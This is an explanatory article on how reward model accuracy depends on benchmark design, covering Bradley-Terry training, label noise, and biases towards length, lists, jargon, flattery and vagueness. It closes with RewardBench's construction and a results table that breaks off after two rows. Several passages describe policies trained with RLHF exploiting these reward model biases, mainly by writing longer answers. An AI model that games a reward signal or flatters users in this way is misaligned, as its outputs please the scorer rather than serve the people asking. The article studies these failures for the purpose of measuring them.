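# Reward model accuracy: how benchmark difficulty and shortcut features change the score

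## What reward model accuracy measures, and how a shortcut can raise or lower it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. This estimate replaces a person's judgment, or a check such as running a program's tests. Developers of language models use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage of training, the language model, called the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to choose among finished answers, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*. The simplest way to choose is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score.

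A reward model that ranks answers wrongly will steer training or selection towards worse answers, so researchers test reward models before using them. The tests usually consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, the better labelled "chosen" and the worse labelled "rejected". Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

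A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the pairs it is tested on. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. On it, one openly available reward model of about 7 billion parameters scored 97.8% on ordinary chat pairs and 50.7% on a harder set. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on both. The model was the same in both tests, so the gap must come from how its scoring rule worked on each set of pairs.

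### Training on preference pairs

Training starts from a stock of preference pairs. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. Developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer on top, which outputs a single score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with human choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

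P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

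Loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss when the chosen answer leads by three points, 0.69 when the two answers tie, and 3.05 when the rejected answer leads by three points. The gradient of the loss with respect to the lead has magnitude 1 − σ(lead), so training has the largest effect on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

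The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. If an answer about cooking scores 4 and an answer about law scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

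The loss also doesn't account for why the chosen answer is better, so any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected answers can lower it, whether or not that feature relates to quality. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the weak point of Bradley-Terry training, because surface differences can happen to match the labels and the objective then encourages the model to rely on them.

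The model just described is a classifier reward model, and most of the evidence in this field concerns this type. Benchmarks also test two alternatives. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still contains an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model from which training started, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from that reference. (The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt.) The other alternative is an LLM judge. The evaluator prompts a language model to pick the best answer or rate each answer separately, then reads the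 verdict from its text instead of using a scoring layer.

### Counting correct pairs

For a test set D with |D| pairs, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write accuracy as

Accuracy = (1/|D|) × Σ I[r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)]

where the sum runs over all pairs and I[·] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 50%.

The indicator does not record the size of the lead, which varies a great deal between pairs. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same dialogue data from the AI company Anthropic, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the ten leads on every pair. In one pair, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies. The average lead was 9.16. In another, the prompt asks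 for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers are short questions about what kind of running or program the user wants. The average lead was 0.0027. Ranking either pair correctly adds one point to the count. A test set made mostly of pairs like the first will therefore give high accuracy to many models that differ a good deal in which answers they can tell apart.

### Shortcut learning

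In reward modeling, a shortcut is a surface feature, such as length or formatting, that predicts the label in some data without making the answer better. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more broadly as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified new pictures with the same layout almost perfectly. When the shapes were moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had relied on position instead of shape.

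The ordinary test didn't reveal this because machine-learning researchers typically split one dataset at random into training and test sets. Position predicts the label equally well in both, so a rule based on position and a rule based on shape get the same score. Distinguishing the two rules requires test data in which position doesn't predict the label as well.

Researchers found a similar shortcut problem to the one in preference data when they studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For the large SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, but the classifier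 was right 67% of the time without seeing it, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the workers' wording gave clues to the label. They often used a negation to contradict a premise, and they added a purpose to write something merely possible, such as that a woman is selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family".

They then split the test set by whether the classifier that never saw the premise had answered correctly. Three strong models of the time, which did read the premise, scored 92 to 93% on the items that classifier got right and 69 to 73% on the items it got wrong. Even the lower range is about twice the chance level of one in three, so these models were using information from the premise as well as the cue. Their overall accuracy of about 85% does not show how much each contributed. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language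 Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers without the premise also do well on inference datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers.

The evidence from Wang and colleagues on preference data is only suggestive. When they trained a reward model only on the 10% of pairs with the largest leads, the training loss dropped quickly towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. They attribute this to simple surface patterns in those pairs. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not isolate the patterns.

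### A model with two numbers

The following calculation uses invented values to illustrate how much a shortcut can change an accuracy score. Real reward models may not behave exactly this way.

Suppose that the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected answer is the sum of three parts. The content signal c is the average lead that the chosen answer earns by being better. The shortcut effect s is the lead that goes to whichever answer has the surface feature. The rest is noise, everything else that moves the difference from pair to pair, and it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model orders the pair correctly when the sum is above zero. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, accuracy is then

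- Φ(c + s) on aligned pairs, where the shortcut favours the chosen answer
- Φ(c) on neutral pairs, where it favours neither
- Φ(c − s) on opposed pairs, where it favours the rejected answer

With c = 0.5 and s = 1, these come to 93%, 69% and 31%. In the table, this model stays fixed and only the mix of aligned and opposed pairs in the test set changes. For comparison, the right-hand column shows a second imaginary model with a stronger content signal (c = 1) and no shortcut.

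| Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs | Model with c = 0.5, s = 1 | Model with c = 1, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 93% | 84% |
| 90% | 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% | 31% | 84% |

The first model's accuracy falls from 87% to 37% without any change in its parameters. On the test set with 90% aligned pairs, it also scores higher than the second model, which is twice as sensitive to content. Someone choosing a reward model from that test set would pick the one less sensitive to content, and couldn't tell this from the score alone.

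When half the pairs are aligned and half are opposed, a shortcut alone can't raise accuracy above 50%, so a model with c = 0 scores 50% however large s is. But the balanced score of 62% is still below the 69% that the first model reaches on neutral pairs. For any positive c, a shortcut loses more accuracy on opposed pairs than it gains on aligned ones, because it can't improve the result on pairs the model already orders correctly. A balanced test set therefore penalises reliance on the shortcut, while a neutral one doesn't measure it. The better choice for a benchmark depends on how often the feature will differ between the answers that the reward model compares in use.

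Separating c from s takes two accuracy figures, one from aligned pairs and one from opposed pairs. Inverting Φ gives c + s from the first and c − s from the second. RM-Bench compares the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, which allows a rough check of this arithmetic. It reports that one leading reward model scored 89.0% on pairs where style favours the right answer, 74.7% where it favours neither, and 46.6% where it favours the wrong answer. The first and last figures imply c ≈ 0.57 and s ≈ 0.66, which predicts 72% for the middle one, about three points too low. This is a decent fit for a model with two free parameters, applied to averages over chat, code, mathematics and safety, but it doesn't prove that scores add up in this way.

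### Four reasons for a low score

The simplest reason for low accuracy is a small difference in quality. If the two answers are nearly equally good, c is near zero and accuracy on neutral pairs approaches 50%. It is 69% at c = 0.5 and 54% at c = 0.1. It does not fall below 50%, apart from sampling error, which can be large because benchmarks often report results on subsets of 100 pairs or fewer. With 100 pairs, the standard error near chance level is five percentage points, so a score of 45% is consistent with guessing but a score of 31% is not.

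An opposed shortcut can push accuracy well below chance. On a test set of only opposed pairs, accuracy falls below 50% whenever s is larger than c. With the values above, it also falls below 50% in mixed sets once fewer than about 31% of the pairs are aligned. A score reliably below 50% is in one sense better than a score of 50%, because it shows that the reward model's scores carry information about the pairs and that something systematic has reversed the order. It also means that best-of-N sampling on answers like these would pick the worse one more often than a random draw would.

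Some benchmarks offer more than two answers. If one answer out of four is right, random guessing scores 25%, and other scores shift too, because the right answer has to outscore three others. For example, without the shortcut and assuming independent noise in each answer's score, the imaginary model with c = 0.5 scores 69% on pairs but about 46% with four answers. The model is equally good in both cases, so a fair comparison of the two percentages has to account for their chance levels of 50% and 25%.

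The last reason is label noise, meaning pairs whose "chosen" label is wrong or disputed. Let A be a model's true accuracy and η the share of wrong labels. A correct ordering counts as correct only when the label is right, and a wrong ordering counts as correct when the label is wrong, so

Observed accuracy = (1 − η)A + η(1 − A) = 50% + (1 − 2η)(A − 50%)

The second form shows that noise multiplies every score's distance from 50% by 1 − 2η. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, a model at 69% falls to 61%, and a model at 31% rises to 39%. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, noise of this kind cannot push a score below chance, but it can hide a below-chance score by moving it closer to 50%.

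The formula assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent of the reward model's. Suppose instead that annotators err mainly where the worse answer has the attractive surface feature. On those mislabeled pairs, the shortcut and the label both favor the worse answer. The model with c = 0.5 and s = 1 orders only 31% of them correctly, but is scored as correct on the other 69%. A model with the same content signal and no shortcut is scored as correct on 31%. Such shared mistakes can raise a model's measured accuracy above the ceiling of 1 − η that independent noise would impose, and more careful use of the same test set will not reveal this.

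### How low the ceiling is

Older test sets, drawn from the human preference data of earlier RLHF projects, contain a lot of noise. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on these sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree with one another. They cite Wang and colleagues, who report 63% average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among the labellers OpenAI employed for training data.

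An agreement rate is only loosely a ceiling on accuracy, though. If the researchers' judgments define the truth, 63% agreement means that a perfect model would score about 63% against the crowd workers' labels. If instead two labellers err independently, each with probability η, they agree with probability (1 − η)² + η². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each errs about 16% of the time, so a perfect model would score about 84% against either of them. Several models in Lambert and colleagues' own results average close to 75% over four older test sets. That average includes sets to which the 60 to 70% range may not apply, but it is a reason to treat the range as a rule of thumb. A score of 72% may be close to the best attainable on these sets, but it would leave many errors to explain on pairs where the rejected answer has a checkable flaw, such as a bug in a program.

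Disagreements between annotators also include both outright errors and ties. An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a small test in which trained internal annotators and hired members of the public compared 209 pairs of answers. They could rate either answer better or call them equal. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter or so, one group preferred an answer and the other called them equal. If a dataset forces a choice on such pairs, the labels will be close to random, and even a perfect model will match about half of them.

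Wang and colleagues found signs of both wrong labels and near-ties in Anthropic's data. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average lead across their ten reward models was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher despite having been trained on those labels. They also had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest leads, 54.4% of those with leads near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Training a new model on only the fifth of the data with the lowest leads produced accuracy below chance. Reversing those labels fixed this, so the wrong labels still held usable information. Training on the next fifth produced accuracy of about 50%, because near-ties held almost no usable information.

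The method could also put correct labels on opposed pairs in the lowest group, because ten models trained on the same pairs will share the same shortcuts. GPT-4's labels are the only outside check on this, and the researchers call them imperfect.

Not every disputed pair has a right label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers given with no preference behind them. For the last group, η has no clear meaning. Reward model scores also don't reliably show which pairs are disputed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs on which annotators disagreed with pairs on which none of them rejected the majority's choice, and found that reward models gave leads of similar size on both, even after training on every annotator's label. A lead near zero can identify two interchangeable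 answers, like the questions about running, but it will miss many pairs on which people hold firm and opposite views. To find those, a benchmark builder has to ask several people about each pair.

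## How reward models come to rely on length and other surface cues

Researchers have studied length more closely than any other surface cue in reward models. Early RLHF researchers noticed that policies wrote longer answers after training, and mostly blamed the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the increase mainly to the reward models and the preference pairs used to train them.

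### A weak rule that the scores follow closely

The study uses three datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT contains 19,600 pairs of long answers to open questions, labeled by human readers. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a language model wrote under different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful for the rejected reply. Nobody compared the two replies, so the labels reflect only the instructions.

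Singhal and colleagues first counted how often the longer answer was chosen, then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset. For each model, they calculated the correlation between length and score across eight answers to the same prompt and averaged it over prompts. They then repeated the training on data balanced for length.

| Dataset | Accuracy of "prefer the longer answer" | Accuracy of reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
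|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The length rule is weak on all three datasets, yet the scores follow length closely. Both can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on how large the differences in score are. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would minimise its loss on WebGPT by scoring that answer higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points. This would lower the average loss by less than 1% compared with scoring every pair as a tie. But if the model has learned little else about the answers, even a small effect of length will decide their order.

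The training records suggest that the models had learned little besides a preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the chosen answer's lead on every training pair, meaning its score minus the rejected answer's score. They averaged the leads for each pair, grouped the pairs by this average, and checked how often the longer answer was the chosen one in each group. Most pairs had an average lead near zero. The longer answer was usually the chosen one where the lead was large and positive, but the rejected answer was longer in the great majority of the model's confident errors, where the lead was large and negative. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

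Some of these confident errors may be errors in the labels, like those Wang and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. But mislabelled pairs alone wouldn't explain why the errors correlate with length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was chosen, has an outsized effect on training. They tested this by training only on low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, so the easy pairs can't be the whole cause.

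### What balancing fixed

To balance a dataset, they grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens (words or parts of words). They then discarded pairs until, for example, the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer than the rejected one as often as it was 20 tokens shorter.

Balancing the data removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. If the test pairs favour longer answers as the original data did, some of the lost points had come from length rather than from judging content. Balancing also shrinks the training set, by at least 11% on WebGPT given how uneven the pairs were. Even so, the WebGPT model's 52.6% accuracy is barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had little besides length to rely on. The Stack model still ordered 61.9% of pairs correctly without favouring length, so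 it had learned something about the answers themselves. A policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than before RLHF, averaging 148 tokens instead of 203, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time to answers from a policy trained with the unbalanced model.

On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. This may be because balancing only stops length alone from predicting the label, though the paper did not test this explanation. For example, if the helpful replies contain more suggestions, a reward model can learn to favour suggestions, and new answers with more suggestions will tend to be longer.

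Reward models do not inherently favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a short refusal is often the better answer, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length.

### When longer answers are also better

A reward model that favours thorough, well-organised answers may be right to do so, because people like them. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate thing to reward, since longer answers may be more informative. One of their examples, a question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, fits this view. Before RLHF, the policy answered paper cups and plastic cups, in a few words. After RLHF, it gave the correct answer, iron nails and aluminium nails, in a long paragraph. Another example, a question about why adults don't roll out of bed, fits less well. Before RLHF, the policy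 gave one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, it gave a paragraph of loosely related possibilities, ending with the claim that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

They also ran RLHF with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators (prompted OpenAI models) preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The similar results suggest that the reward models added little beyond a preference for length, though the annotators may have been biased towards length themselves.

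That explanation is incomplete, because extra words alone were not enough. In a second comparison, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model kept out repetition and padding, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew longer still on these two datasets and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

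A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of a shortcut, because longer answers often have more content. Separating the effects of length and content requires answers that differ in length but as little as possible in content, and a way to know which answer people would choose.

### Rewritten answers, judged by models and by people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such a test for five features:

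- length, meaning wordiness
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon, or needless technical vocabulary
- sycophancy, or agreeing with and flattering the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

GPT-4o produced the counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. It first answered a prompt, then rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, such as length, with the aim of changing nothing else. Any rewrite also changes small things such as word choice and polish, so comparing this version with the original would be unfair. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the new version again to weaken the feature. The test compares the two rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel.

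The researchers used 100 prompts for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. For sycophancy, the researchers generated prompts that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used research questions about language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human preference. The four reward models were open, had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

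Skew is how often the judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority disagree about a pair. Averaged over the five features and four reward models, the reward model and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs.

| Feature | Reward models prefer the version with more of it | Human majority prefers it | Disagreement |
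|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at most about 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |

The limit for length follows from the average and the other figures. The paper also reports about 15% disagreement on structure, which would lower that limit slightly.

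These figures partly answer the objection. A reward model is meant to predict human preference, so favouring the longer version is a fault only to the extent that the model does so more often than people do. The reward models exceeded the human rate by 26 percentage points for length and 27 for jargon. They did not exceed it for structure, even though they chose the list nine times out of ten. A test that measured only the models' preferences would have made structure look like the worst of the five biases.

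If reward models choose the longer answer 26 percentage points more often than people do, they must disagree with people on at least 26% of pairs. Disagreement above this minimum has other causes, and it is large for jargon. Two judges choosing independently at the rates in the table would disagree on about 49% of pairs, and the measured figure is slightly higher. The reward models' choices therefore gave almost no information about which jargon-heavy answers people liked.

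LLM judges had similar problems, though not with the same features. Three commercial models preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

### How much the training data explains

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for these features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators' labels marked it as the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Both features predict the label, though jargon does so only slightly, and a reward model could learn to rely on them as Singhal's models did on length.

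The training data explains the other features less well. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation between the feature and the human choice was about the same in the training pairs as in the rewritten pairs. But in the rewritten pairs, people mostly rejected the longer version, while the reward models mostly chose it. Over all five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. This may be right for jargon, but a model that amplified a slight human preference against length would strongly favor shorter responses. Length may correlate with other features that people do like in ordinary pairs, or the preference may come from the underlying language model. Correlations with one feature at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

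### When the raters are swayed too

The comparison with people depends on the quality of their judgments, and the three raters often split two to one. The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, after removing ties and full splits. Agreement on length was 71.9%. Since the lowest possible value is 66.7%, this implies that only about 16% of the votes on length were unanimous. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, although raters could also call a pair a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The share of unanimous votes was 22% for sycophancy, 42% for structure and 57% for vagueness.

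For length, then, the majority vote on any one pair is a poor guide, and even an ideal reward model would often disagree with it. The overall rate at which the majority favoured the longer version is more reliable. Random votes would have put that rate at about half, and 33.7% of roughly 90 pairs is too far from half to be chance. The excess of 26 points therefore deserves more trust than the disagreement rate.

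There are also doubts about what the raters responded to. The instructions told them to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice in writing, and most people reading a chatbot's answer do neither. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that seeing two nearly identical answers side by side also makes the difference between them easy to notice. They use this to explain why people liked structure more, and jargon less, on the rewritten pairs than in the training data. For vagueness, the researchers did the rating themselves because the questions needed expertise. They had chosen research questions because a vague answer to one is a clear flaw, so their low opinion of vagueness is partly built into the test.

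Some rewrites also change more than the feature being tested. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol, a stress hormone. In its example for vagueness, the vague answer puts its points under labelled headings, while the specific one is in prose. Reward models strongly favour structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for that layout.

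Bias in a reward model is harder to judge when human raters also favor the surface feature. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, so by this measure the reward models are not too sycophantic. But the comparison only shows whether a reward model exaggerates human preferences. It doesn't show whether those preferences are a good standard, and anyone who thinks people should resist flattery would say they aren't. When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether the feature makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

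### Preferences for particular models' answers

Answers from one language model share many habits of style at once, and a reward model can favour the whole bundle. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for this by comparing reward model scores with the ratings on Chatbot Arena. The site turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

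Expected win rate of A against B = 1/(1 + 10^((Elo_B − Elo_A)/400))

Zhu and colleagues used five reward models to score two dozen policies' answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark. Average scores mostly rose with the policies' Elo ratings, but some policies scored far too high for their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model from Google's Gemma family given extra training on preference data. Its rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1272, which implies it should win 42% of their comparisons. Based on the mismatch Zhu and colleagues report for one of the Skywork reward models, it would win about 79% under that model's scores.

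The policies that scored too high had all gone through preference training. When Zhu and colleagues ranked all 228 policies with answers on AlpacaEval by reward, many small preference-trained models came out near the top. This result is consistent with preference training teaching policies the same surface habits that reward models learn from similar data, but it doesn't establish the cause.

Zhu and colleagues also counted features in the answers from this pair of policies. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers the Skywork model chose as in those it rejected, and bold text 1.2 times as often, while length hardly differed. This may only mean that the favoured policy uses more emojis, since they would then be more common in chosen answers whatever the reason its answers won. The Elo standard has weaknesses too. Arena voters may be as susceptible to style as other raters, and a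 rating averages over prompts that differ from those in AlpacaEval.

Reward models may also favour answers from relatives of their base model, the language model to which developers added the scoring layer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

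Fein and colleagues measured a more general cue, how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated the probability a given language model assigns to the text and subtracted the median for nine other language models. A high value means that the answer resembles that model's writing more than the others'. The correlations between this value and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. These account for only 4 to 16% of the variance in how the answers rank. They may also partly reflect quality, since a stronger language model's style could go with better answers.

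### Biases in recent reward models

The reward models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in 2026. Fein and colleagues tested one model from 2023 for contrast and four recent ones, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They found biases in all five, though the length bias had changed direction.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct one of about 477 words. The 2023 model ranked the short correct answer above the wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, but ranked the wordy correct answer above the wrong one 83.7% of the time. The recent models scored lower with the wordy version. The leading Skywork model fell from 75.2% to 67.7%, and a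 model from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues attribute these drops to training data curated against wordiness, which seems to have overcorrected. However, the language model that added the words may also have added mistakes or confusion, and Fein and colleagues, unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, had no human judgments to compare with.

On RewardBench 2, however, the same recent models' scores still rise with length, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, even though scores for different prompts aren't comparable, and good answers in the benchmark may simply be longer. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiments. This suggests that a simple preference for length has become much weaker,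 although the comparison is imprecise because the policies and prompts differ.

Other biases are still strong. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points when the wrong answer was stated directly. The drop was larger for the leading Skywork model than for the 2023 model. Accuracy also depended on the correct option's position in a list of choices. Recent models tended to do better when it came first, and the effect was large in mathematics but small on general knowledge.

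Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They used questions with a known right answer and kept only those that the reward model got right when the prompt contained no opinion. When they added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the recent models gave that answer the highest score in 24 to 58% of cases, and the 2023 model did so in 63%. These are errors whatever human raters might have preferred, because the right answer is known. Some may not come from favoring agreement, since changing the prompt can disturb the scores in other ways. When the user suggested the right answer instead, the Skywork leader still got wrong 11% of the questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

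## RewardBench: easy and adversarial pairs in one benchmark

A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 97.8% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 50.7% on its harder ones. Within the harder set, it ordered 90% of the pairs correctly in one part and about 30% in three others, so its near-chance average was not the result of guessing. The parts differ mainly in who wrote the two answers and which instruction each answer was written for.

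### Where the answers came from

Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 pairs in four sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. For most pairs, they chose answers whose sources or ratings implied a difference in quality and then checked the pairs by hand, instead of asking people which answer they preferred.

RewardBench's Chat category has 358 pairs. In the easiest 100, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. Another 190 pair an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. The remaining 68 come from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which a language model grades the answers, and pair an answer rated 9 or 10 with one rated 5 or lower.

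Chat Hard has 456 pairs. Only 37 come from MT-Bench, with closer ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6). The other 419 come from LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it to test whether LLM judges prefer the answer that does what the instruction asks. They took 100 of its pairs, the Natural set, from existing preference data, and edited or discarded candidates until each pair had an objectively better answer. In the other 319, the Adversarial set, the rejected answer departs from the instruction but often reads better than the chosen one. The researchers produced these in four ways:

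- Neighbor (134 pairs): They searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original but different in meaning. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered the original. The rejected answer is the dataset's own answer to the similar instruction, which a stronger model or a person had written.
- GPTInst (92 pairs): GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and ChatGPT answered it.
- GPTOut (47 pairs): GPT-4 answered the original instruction, but with orders to write something unhelpful that looks right. It usually failed, by giving either a correct answer or an obviously bad one, so few of these pairs survived.
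- Manual (46 pairs): The researchers made up the pairs themselves.

One Neighbor pair asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The chosen answer is just "96". The rejected answer explains in two sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and ends with the formula 6s². LLaMA had originally answered 144, and the researchers corrected it to 96 by hand.

Zeng and colleagues also filtered the candidates for the Adversarial set by difficulty. They prompted ChatGPT in four ways to judge each pair, showed it the pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs for correctness.

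As a result, the stronger model usually wrote the better answer in Chat, but in Neighbor and GPTInst a stronger writer usually produced the worse one, because it was answering a different question. A reward model that could detect only which answer came from the stronger writer would do very well on Chat and badly on these two subsets.

Favouring longer answers helps less on Chat than it might seem. Lambert and colleagues knew of the length bias that Singhal and colleagues had found, and designed RewardBench so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. In one group of 95 Chat pairs, the two models' answers have the same average length, and more than ten reward models still scored above 90%. The design removes the advantage of favouring longer answers and makes that preference a disadvantage on pairs where the better answer is shorter, like the one about the cube.

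### Scores within a single model

The table shows six of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested. The first three are classifier reward models. The last three are chat models trained with DPO, for which the researchers calculated the implicit reward.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 76.8% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
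| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% |
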